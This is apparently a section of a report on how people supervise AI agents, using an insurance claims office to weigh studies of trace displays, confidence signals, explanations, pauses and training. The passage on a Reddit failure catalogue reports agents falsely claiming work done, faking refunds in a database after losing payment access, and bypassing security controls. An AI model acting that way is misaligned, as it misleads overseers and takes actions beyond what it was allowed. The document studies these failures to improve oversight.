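On average, participants liked the specification best. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well each would help them check an answer, they put the full trace first, even though people in the first study had missed many errors when using it. The claims office therefore shouldn't choose a display by asking handlers which one feels most thorough.

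### Why a sensible-looking process misleads

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that the process "looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows the steps but not how the agent carried them out, which is usually where the error lies. For example, "Open the price list, find the youth price, multiply by four" is the right procedure even if the agent guessed the price.

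Suppose an agent's steps look sensible in 90% of its correct runs and 85% of its wrong ones, and an awkward claim has a 16% chance of containing an error before the handler opens it. If she reads the steps and they look sensible, that chance falls only to 15%. She has learned almost nothing about whether this payment is right, although she may feel that she has checked it.

Plans have the same weakness. In the experiment by He and colleagues on everyday tasks, half of the participants could only read the agent's plans, and the other half could edit them. Everyone then said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average score was 50% or 51% in every group, so letting people edit the plans did not improve calibration. Three of the six original plans were flawless,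 so someone who trusted every plan without reading it would also have scored 50%.

The task-level results are even more discouraging. Averaged over the tasks, people who could only read the plans trusted 87% of the flawless plans and 87% of the flawed ones, so their sensitivity, in signal detection terms, was zero.

Editing did help with one bad plan, which put two currency transactions into a single step. The agent then carried out only one of them. Nobody who had to accept this plan got a correct result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. But people also edited correct plans, such as one for setting an alarm. The agent succeeded in 95% of runs when it worked from that plan unaided, and in 75% when people could edit the plan first.

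When the task was a trip to Japan, the agent's plan was flawless, but it usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing the plan could not have exposed this error, because the agent made it later, while carrying out the plan. The agent succeeded in 6% of runs when it worked alone and in 23% when people checked each step as it happened.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, and some of the flaws were technical, which participants knew about only from a short tutorial. Claims handlers would probably do better with plans for settling claims. Still, the experiment suggests that a plan helps people check whether the agent has understood the task, but that approving the plan is little evidence that the work will be right.

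### Faster checks, but no more errors caught

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement carried a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the evidence was missing, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Users could click a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers were wrong.

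The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. When people caught an error, they took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new display. The standard deviation across judgements was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation. A correction for small samples reduces this to 0.65. The minus sign in the table means that the new display was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

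| | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Share of all judgements that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed the error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Participants made 48 judgements with each display and got 37 right with the new one, compared with 35 with the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra right judgements came from rejecting fewer correct answers. The new display may therefore have saved people time and prevented a few false alarms, but it did not help them catch more wrong answers.

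Even the time saving is uncertain, because its interval includes zero and people may have caught different errors with each display. Across all judgements, the average time fell by only 5%, from 233 seconds to 221. A saving of that size would cut the cost of the claims office's check from $20 to $19 and the break-even catch rate from 25% to about 24%.

The harm from the rise in confidence could outweigh the benefit of the time saved, because a handler who feels fairly sure about a payment will approve it rather than ask a colleague. With the new display, people were on average more confident about the errors they missed than about those they caught (4.82 against 4.23). The green ticks may be part of the reason. The display showed a tick even when the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, and one participant remarked that a tick makes the system look completely certain.

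The study had only 12 participants, so none of these results is firm. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference in results between the two displays. Busy handlers would redo the task less often. The researchers also wrote all the requirements and assumptions by hand, and software that generated them would make mistakes.

### When the agent's own account is wrong

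All the displays in these three studies drew on the agent's own record of its actions, and agents sometimes report work they haven't done. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI. They used a language model to pick out 4,367 posts describing an agent carrying out a task in a way the poster had not expected. They sorted these failures into 23 kinds, including ignoring an instruction, continuing without making progress, and acting without asking. False reports of the agent's own actions made up about 10% of the failures.

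The posts do not show how often agents fail, since people mostly write about bad experiences and the language model missed about a third of the failures it was looking for. They are more useful as a catalogue of what to design for. For a survey, the team had a language model turn real posts into short scenarios, several of which describe failures that a final summary would hide:

- A coding assistant reported that it had created one file and updated three others. The new file was empty and the other three had not changed.
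- An agent was processing refunds when the company changed the keys to its payment system. The agent could no longer make payments, so it edited the refund records in the database instead. The records showed refunds that nobody had received, until an audit found them.
- An agent announced that it had finished turning a website into a mobile app, but several core features were missing.
- An agent confirmed that a program ran a safety check on its data and cited the line of code. That line was only a comment, and nothing in the program ran the check.

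The refund failure could easily happen in a claims office. A handler who reads "payment sent" in the agent's summary, or even in the claim record, can't tell whether any money has moved. The screen should show the payment status from the bank or the payment system, which the agent can't edit.

Mittal and colleagues showed the scenarios to 73 experienced users of agents, who each rated five kinds of failure for how serious they were and how easy they were to notice. The failures they rated as more serious tended to be the ones they rated as harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly reversed. Bypassing a security control and taking a consequential action without asking were among the failures rated both serious and hard to notice. Participants rated unnecessary requests for permission among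 the least serious.

These are opinions about how noticeable the failures were, and nobody measured whether people actually noticed them. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. Those who had experienced a failure also thought it less serious and easier to notice than those who could only imagine it, so part of the pattern may be fear of the unfamiliar. But people who had overlooked a failure would have said they had never experienced it.

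A manager deciding what the display should reveal will get a fuller list of failures by showing handlers concrete examples and asking whether they have seen anything similar than by just asking what has gone wrong. At the start of the survey, only 36 of the 73 people could describe a specific failure they had experienced, and between them they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds. Once they had read the scenarios, each of the 23 was recognised from experience by at least one person.

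Mittal and colleagues recommend replacing the agent's report with evidence recorded by the system itself, such as screenshots or a short replay. They also suggest grouping actions by the goal they serve instead of listing them chronologically. Both ideas fit the failures they found, though they did not test either.

### Watching the agent live

People who watch an agent live don't have to rely on its report, but watching makes other demands on them. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested supervision on mock websites designed to manipulate visitors. One had a pre-ticked box that shared the visitor's data, and another slipped an extra item into the basket. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised eight others by watching recordings of Operator, a web agent from OpenAI. They could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip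 the rest if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

Tang and colleagues report that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results for each task show that it helped in only ten. In those ten, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone. In two tasks they avoided it less often, and in the other four everyone avoided it either way. Averaged over all 16, people avoided it 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising.

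Much of that gain may have come from the agent. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided the manipulation in 11 of the 16 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. With a supervisor, more than 90% of runs avoided the manipulation in each of those 11 tasks. In the other five, the figures were 82%, 80%, 50%, 33% and 25%. Supervisors did worst on the decisions that the agent left to them, although these tasks were also harder for people working alone, and each figure comes from only about ten people.

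People also succeeded partly by abandoning tasks. They often stopped when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and the researchers counted this as avoiding the manipulation. A claims handler who did the same would stop some bad payments but also delay many good ones.

Supervising narrowed people's attention to whatever the agent was doing. Several looked only at the product it had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." People reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of the tasks they did alone. The screen showed the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions that went by too quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. The experiment did not measure workload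 separately, so the evidence on it comes from these interviews.

Tang and colleagues suggest reducing the switching by marking the relevant parts directly on the page and adding a compact timeline and simple controls to pause and undo. They also want the agent to show which options it considered and which parts of a page it read before it requests approval. In the claims office, a handler with 20 claims a day can't watch every run, so she depends mostly on what she sees when a run stops for her to approve a payment.

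### One claim file, shown badly and then well

Suppose the agent has finished work on claim 3318, for damp in a kitchen after a pipe burst. It is an awkward claim, so a handler has to approve the payment. The screen shows a plan with every step ticked, a link to the trace, and this summary:

> The policy is active, the damage is consistent with a burst pipe and the documents are in order. Recommended payment: $1,400.

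The handler would see the same screen if the wall had been damp for years, or if the invoice belonged to the flat next door. She could find out by reading the trace and opening the documents, but nothing on the screen gives her a reason to. A better screen would show the same claim like this:

| Requirement | Evidence found | Assumption made | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy covered the date of the damage | Policy record: cover from January to December. Claim form: damage on 3 March | None | Nothing missing |
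| The burst pipe caused the damage | Plumber's invoice: "replaced split pipe under sink". Three photographs of a damp wall | All the damp came from this pipe | Any statement of how long the wall had been damp |
| The invoice is for the insured flat | Invoice gives the street and building | The plumber worked in the claimant's flat | A flat number on the invoice |
| The payment is the repair cost less the claimant's share | Two estimates, $1,650 and $2,300. Claimant's share: $250 | The lower estimate covers all the repairs: $1,650 − $250 = $1,400 | A list of the work included in the lower estimate |

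The handler can now see three questions to settle before she approves the payment, and a call to the plumber may answer two of them. Each piece of evidence should link to the relevant place in the source document, so that she can read the invoice itself instead of the agent's description of it.

The office should write the requirements once for each type of claim, because the agent could leave out a requirement it had failed to consider. The software can tick the first row, because it can compare the dates in the policy record and the claim form without relying on the agent's judgement. The other rows should stay unticked until the handler has dealt with the assumption. She should also be able to correct an assumption and have the agent continue from that step, which several participants in the first Magentic-UI study asked for. If the plumber tells her that half the damp is old, the agent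 can recalculate the sum without collecting the documents again.

The assumptions column is the hardest to fill reliably, because the agent may not list a choice it made without weighing alternatives. An empty cell therefore does not prove that the agent assumed nothing. Two participants in the third study suspected omissions when a list was very short, and handlers should be equally wary.

Before adopting the new screen, the manager can try it in the 40-claim test, with ten handlers using each screen. That gives 100 planted errors per screen, enough to detect a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 55% but not to 45%. She should also compare how confident handlers were in their decisions on claims where they missed an error. If the new screen raises that confidence but not the catch rate, the office should keep the old screen.

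## Using confidence signals, explanations and pauses

Even with a good screen, the handler decides how closely to look at it. Designers try to influence that decision with cues, such as a figure for the agent's confidence, an explanation of its choice, a pause before she can approve, or the name they give the agent. A useful cue makes her more doubtful of wrong work than of right work. On awkward claims, where 16% of payments are wrong, each percentage point added to her hit rate saves an average of $3.20 per claim (0.01 × 0.16 × $2,000). If her objection overturns the payment, each point added to her false-alarm rate costs $4.20 (0.01 × 0.84 × $500). The office therefore loses money on a cue that raises both rates equally, because the cue has only made her more suspicious.

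### What a confidence figure means

A confidence signal shows how likely the agent is to be right about a particular case, so the user can focus on the doubtful ones. If the signal is a probability, it is calibrated when it matches how often the agent is right. For example, the agent should be right about roughly 90 of every 100 payments it marks as 90% certain. Here, calibration describes the agent's figures, whereas in earlier sections it described people's trust.

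Calibrated confidence figures can still be useless. If an agent pays 960 of 1,000 small claims correctly and marks every one as 96% certain, it is perfectly calibrated, but the handler can't tell which ones to check. A more useful agent would give 99% for the 800 simple claims and 84% for the 200 difficult ones.

An overconfident agent might report 99% confidence for all of them. A handler who believed it would expect two errors among the 200 awkward claims, but there are 32. A $20 check that catches half the errors pays for itself only if the chance of an error is above 2%. She would think the chance was 1%, so she would skip all 200 checks. That would save $4,000 of her time but allow $32,000 of losses that the checks would have prevented.

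People also infer how confident a system is when it gives no figure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible, though untested, that fluent language makes a model seem surer than it should. The review also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% when the suggestion was correct to 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82% to 46%.

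### A traffic light for physicians

Other models can supply the confidence figure, so the signal doesn't depend only on the first model's rating of its own answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with training in AI to work with or without such a signal. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors.

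The treatment group saw a two-part nudge. A line at the top gave ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Each recommendation also came with a numerical rating and a coloured light, based on the average rating from three language models. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

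Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The treatment group averaged 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval, 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because training alone had not been enough in an earlier trial. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that AI-trained physicians in that trial did significantly worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors.

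The score covers the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so a higher score may not mean that physicians rejected more of the wrong advice. The trial also can't separate the effect of the accuracy reminder from that of the light. Half the recommendations were wrong, far more than a physician would normally see, and everyone worked in a single session of about 75 minutes.

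The light may miss some errors because one of the three rating models was GPT-5.1, the model behind the advice, and the others may make some of the same mistakes. Errors that researchers plant are probably easier for other models to recognise than errors that all of them would make. Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 75%, ratings of 100%, 100% and 40% would average 80% and produce an orange light, despite one model's low rating.

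In the claims office, the light should change colour at 98% confidence, the level below which a check is worthwhile, rather than at 96%, the agent's average accuracy. The manager should first compare the confidence ratings with the outcomes of several hundred closed claims. A green light on a wrong payment may do more harm than no light. The green ticks in the third Magentic-UI study may similarly have made people more confident in wrong answers.

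### Why explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom make the effort to check every explanation for faulty reasoning, although designers hope they will. Instead, people form a general impression of the system's competence, and the mere presence of an explanation improves that impression. They then accept more of the system's advice, whether it is right or wrong. In signal detection terms, the explanation shifts the user's threshold for accepting advice without improving her sensitivity, which is her ability to tell right advice from wrong.

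An explanation may also misdescribe how the system reached its answer. In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) criticise the common method of building a second, simpler model to explain the first. They argue that if the second model were completely faithful, the first would no longer be a mystery and would need no explanation. They would rather have qualified experts test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes.

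Some explanations are still useful to a claims handler despite this criticism. For example, the agent might write that it chose the lower repair estimate because that estimate covers all the work. This may not be the real reason for its choice, but the handler can still check whether the statement about the estimate is true. She should treat the explanation as a list of statements to verify, and should not trust the choice more just because the agent gave reasons for it.

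### Three kinds of advice for radiologists

The form of an explanation can matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

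| | Diagnosis only | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for its first choice | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the control group, in percentage points (95% interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed a correct diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

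The rates are given as ranges because they varied with whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Even when GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists with the ranked list usually followed it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so people stop thinking of others. A claims agent that listed five possible causes of damp might likewise lead a handler to overlook a sixth.

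Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise and correct the model's errors. It probably does compared with the ranked list, but radiologists shown reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those shown almost no reasoning. Those shown reasoning also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94%) than when it was right (91%), which is hard to explain if they were checking each step.

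Some of the benefit came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more diagnosis in 20 right when asked to reason step by step than when asked for the diagnosis alone, which could account for up to five of the 7.2 percentage points between those two groups of radiologists. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. It disappeared when the researchers kept only cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, but this also removed cases where the advice might have mattered most.

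GPT-4 working alone did better than every group of radiologists, including those it advised. The radiologists rated the formats as about equally helpful, so a survey would not have revealed the problem with the ranked list.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations have often failed to reduce overreliance because they save people too little effort. They say people weigh doing the task alone, checking the AI's answer and accepting it unchecked. Suppose a claims handler needs 20 minutes to value a claim herself and 18 to verify the agent's written reasoning. Verifying saves her only two minutes, so on a busy day she accepts the agent's figure. If the explanation instead links to the decisive line of an invoice and takes three minutes to verify,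 checking becomes much more attractive.

In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, they followed the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, where working alone took more effort, they followed wrong answers less often when they had an explanation. This reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. People also overrelied less on the AI when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last experiment, participants put a higher financial value on explanations that were easy to follow or that came with a hard maze.

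This account fits the radiology results reasonably well, because a radiologist who reads a page of reasoning still has to interpret the scan. It is also consistent with the finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

Making checking easier may not be enough, though. Grunde-McLaughlin, who also worked on the maze experiments, later found that linking an agent's requirements to its evidence probably made checking faster but did not help people catch more wrong answers. A maze also contains everything needed to find the exit, whereas claim 3318 is missing a flat number. No explanation can supply it, so the handler has to phone the plumber. Handlers are less likely to make that call if their office pays them by the number of claims they close.

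### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they think before accepting an answer. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic time-outs this way before Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice. The researchers asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

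Three designs forced people to think by making them choose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or ask to see it. Two simpler designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. Results did not differ significantly between these two designs, so the confidence figure did not noticeably help.

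| Finding the ingredient to replace | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | No advice given | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all the meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people who got wrong advice still did much worse than people who got none. Overall accuracy barely changed, because people also rejected more good advice. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly roughly 72% of the time with the simple designs and 67% with the forcing designs.

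If handlers' decisions changed by the same amounts as those of the people choosing ingredients, a pause would gain the office about $40 per awkward claim and lose it about $21 per plain one, not counting handlers' time. The exact sums would probably differ for claims, but the contrast between the two kinds of claim supports the recommendation in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) to add friction at critical decision points. Handlers could also come to treat a pause as routine if it appeared on every claim. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites studies in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse and physicians developed alert fatigue.

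When the advice was wrong, people tended to do better with the designs they liked and trusted less. They found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the average difference in how much they wanted to use them was small and could have been due to chance. A manager who dropped a pause because of complaints might be dropping something that worked. When Buçinca and colleagues counted only answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement, people who enjoy effortful thinking gained significantly from forcing, but others did not.

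Another drawback of asking people to answer first is that they may become less open to good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic software's suggestions helped physicians substantially before they had formed a hypothesis, but very little afterwards.

### Questions about an agent's plan

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer is impractical for long tasks, so they need another prompt to think critically. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about the AI's plan. The 214 participants reviewed both the plans and the finished drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

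One group had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". On claim 3318, an assumptions question might be "What did the agent assume when it chose the lower estimate?"

People who answered the assumptions question accepted the fewest faulty plans and drafts, and those who answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed reliably from people who answered no question. The questions did not noticeably increase mental workload. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, despite its worse results.

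A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found the opposite. The assumptions question cut the odds of an accurate judgement to less than half of those with no question. The analysis also found that people judged the faulty plans more accurately than the sound ones, the reverse of the raw results. Both patterns are reversed, so the analysis may have counted wrong judgements as right ones, in which case it would support the assumptions question. Until somebody resolves the conflict, the result is weak evidence either way.

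The groups were also uneven. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to them in rotation, but only 45 people finished in the group given the assumptions question, compared with 60 in the group given no question. Those who stayed may have been more patient. The AI's plans and drafts were fixed in advance, so nobody supervised an agent as it acted.

### Calling the agent an employee

Some companies give an agent a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23% said that their organisation already listed AI agents on its chart. The researchers then gave managers the same five documents, which contained errors, and 20 minutes to review them. They told one group that an AI tool had produced the drafts, another that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them,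 and a third that a human employee called Alex had. The analysis included 813 managers.

Across all the managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Effects appeared only among those whose organisations already listed agents on a chart:

| | No agents on the chart: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Agents on the chart: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
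|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.49 | +0.02 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for another review | 45% | −3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 62% | +1 point | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 12% | +2 points | 19% | +8 points |

F1 combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. The widely repeated figure of 16% worse error-catching comes from a 0.07 fall in F1. Managers who thought a human employee had written the drafts showed no similar decline. In *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Wiles told The New York Times that managers feel responsible for their staff's mistakes and their tools' output, but less so for an AI employee's work.

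Popular accounts often omit that the effect was limited to one group. BCG, the consulting firm where three of the four researchers work, reports in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) that managers found 18% fewer errors, but omits that most were unaffected. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also presents the effect as general. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* more accurately says that the label barely mattered for most managers.

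If 23% of the managers in the experiment had agents on their charts, the effects come from about 187 people, or around 60 per label. Their organisations tended to be larger and were more often in technology or finance, but size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not produce the same pattern. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, which might suggest a track record.

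Wiles interprets the extra requests for review as managers passing the work on. But some of those requests may have been sensible ones from managers who knew they had reviewed badly. The experiment paid managers for requesting another review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them for requesting one if they had caught most.

Other people may not share the managers' view of who is responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that pairing an employee with an AI can make the employee seem mainly responsible. A handler might therefore feel less responsible for a payment while others blame her more for it.

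The employee label has little benefit to offset these risks. According to MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, the label did not increase adoption of AI in the experiment. The claims office can describe its agent as software instead.

### What each cue costs and leaves unsolved

| Cue | Cost | Whom it helps | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence signal | Ratings for every case, and regular comparison with outcomes | People with more cases than they can check, if the ratings separate sound work from doubtful work | Errors that the rating models share, and green lights on wrong work |
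| Explanation | Reading time, and sometimes more trust in wrong advice | People who can verify its statements faster than they can redo the task | Evidence that nobody has collected, and reasons the agent did not actually use |
| Pause or question | Time, irritation and some rejected good advice | People facing doubtful cases, especially those who enjoy effortful thinking | Whether it works with real agents, and whether people start answering by habit |
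| Describing the agent as software | Almost nothing | Perhaps managers whose organisations already treat agents as staff | How to find the errors |

For the claims office, the plain description is the easiest choice because it costs very little. Links from each statement to its source come next, since handlers need them for any serious check. An assumptions question is worth trying on awkward claims. If handler time costs $1 a minute, a question that adds a minute to a review pays for itself when it raises the catch rate by about a third of a percentage point without increasing false alarms. The manager should hold off on the traffic light until there are enough closed claims to calibrate it.

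The sessions were too short to show whether a cue keeps working once people are used to it. Participants spent about 15 minutes on the meals, an hour on the writing plans and 75 minutes on the medical cases. On the job, a handler with four awkward claims a day would answer the assumptions question about 80 times in her first month.

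## Training users and keeping their skills

A pause or a question can make a handler look again at claim 3318, but she will find the problem only if she knows that the plumber's invoice should carry a flat number. Training can teach her how a language model produces its answers (usually called AI literacy), help her recognise the errors this agent makes on claims, and keep her able to settle a claim herself when the agent is off. A course that does one of these may not help with the others. In the seeded-error test with 36 programmers, for example, people with more skill in Python caught more silent errors, but those with more experience of AI agents did not.

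### What a course on AI can do

In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue for teaching people how these systems work. They say people can calibrate their trust only if they have a fairly accurate picture of what a system can do, when it is likely to succeed and how it fails. Without one, people rely on prior attitudes and superficial cues. The method they propose is meant for schools, where pupils might sort animal cards by hand, draw the sorting rules as a diagram and then write them as code. They do not test whether pupils who learn this way rely on AI more sensibly. A claims handler would also need to know things no general course covers, such as which invoices her AI agent misreads.

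Before they tested the traffic light for physicians, Qazi and colleagues ran the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of practical training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

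| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they cover all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the reasoning score on them fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have read the bad advice. The fall was probably larger among those who did.

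The trial cannot show whether the course helped because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, every participant had taken it, leaving no untrained group for comparison. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points on the same advice, the course prevented nearly half of the harm. If they would have lost 14, it prevented none. The trial does show that 20 hours of training were not enough, so an employer who offers staff a half-day course has little reason to relax any other safeguard.

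People may also fail to notice when an AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Their accuracy improved overall, but 26 students became less accurate, compared with 65 who became more accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether it had made their answers better. Hayden and colleagues suggest following such exercises with a debriefing led by teaching staff, where students could learn whether the AI had helped them. Their study had no group without the lecture either.

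Training people in prompting can make them do worse on tasks that AI can't do well. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, first published in 2023, in which AI improved consultants' work on tasks it could do and harmed their work on a task beyond its ability. On that task, consultants who had also received a short overview of prompting did worse than those who had the AI without the overview. The overview may have made them more confident in the tool without teaching them where it failed. Today's models can do far more, but a prompting course still doesn't show people where the models' limits are.

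### Practising on the system's errors

People can experience an aid's errors in training instead of just hearing about them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in their 2008 paper *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also gave no alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and an experimenter told them after each 20-minute session how well they had detected the faults.

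The students then worked for another 100 minutes. The first time the aid missed a fault, 80% of those who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. The second time, the figures were 22% and 18%, so a single real failure had helped the first group about as much as the training had helped the second.

At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had practised with missed alarms had learned to watch for them, but they were no more careful about diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

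The claims agent can fail in both ways. It can propose the wrong sum to a handler, or it can mistake a complicated claim for a simple one and pay it without referring it to her. Practising only on wrong sums probably won't make handlers better at finding payments the agent should have referred to them, so whoever reviews the held payments each afternoon needs separate practice.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used the same simulation in *Misuse of automation* (2010) to test how long such a lesson lasts. Their 88 engineering students first spent about four hours learning the system and diagnosing its faults by hand, and had to pass a test. They were also warned to check every diagnosis. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

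| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, with no earlier failure | Followed it, after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The overall difference is statistically significant, but nearly all of it comes from the shorter run. After 20 correct diagnoses, the students who had seen an early failure did hardly better than the rest. The numbers are too small to show that the lesson wore off, but they are also no basis for expecting the effect of one session to last for months. A handler sees about five correct payments for each wrong one on awkward claims, compared with the 99 she would see on plain claims.

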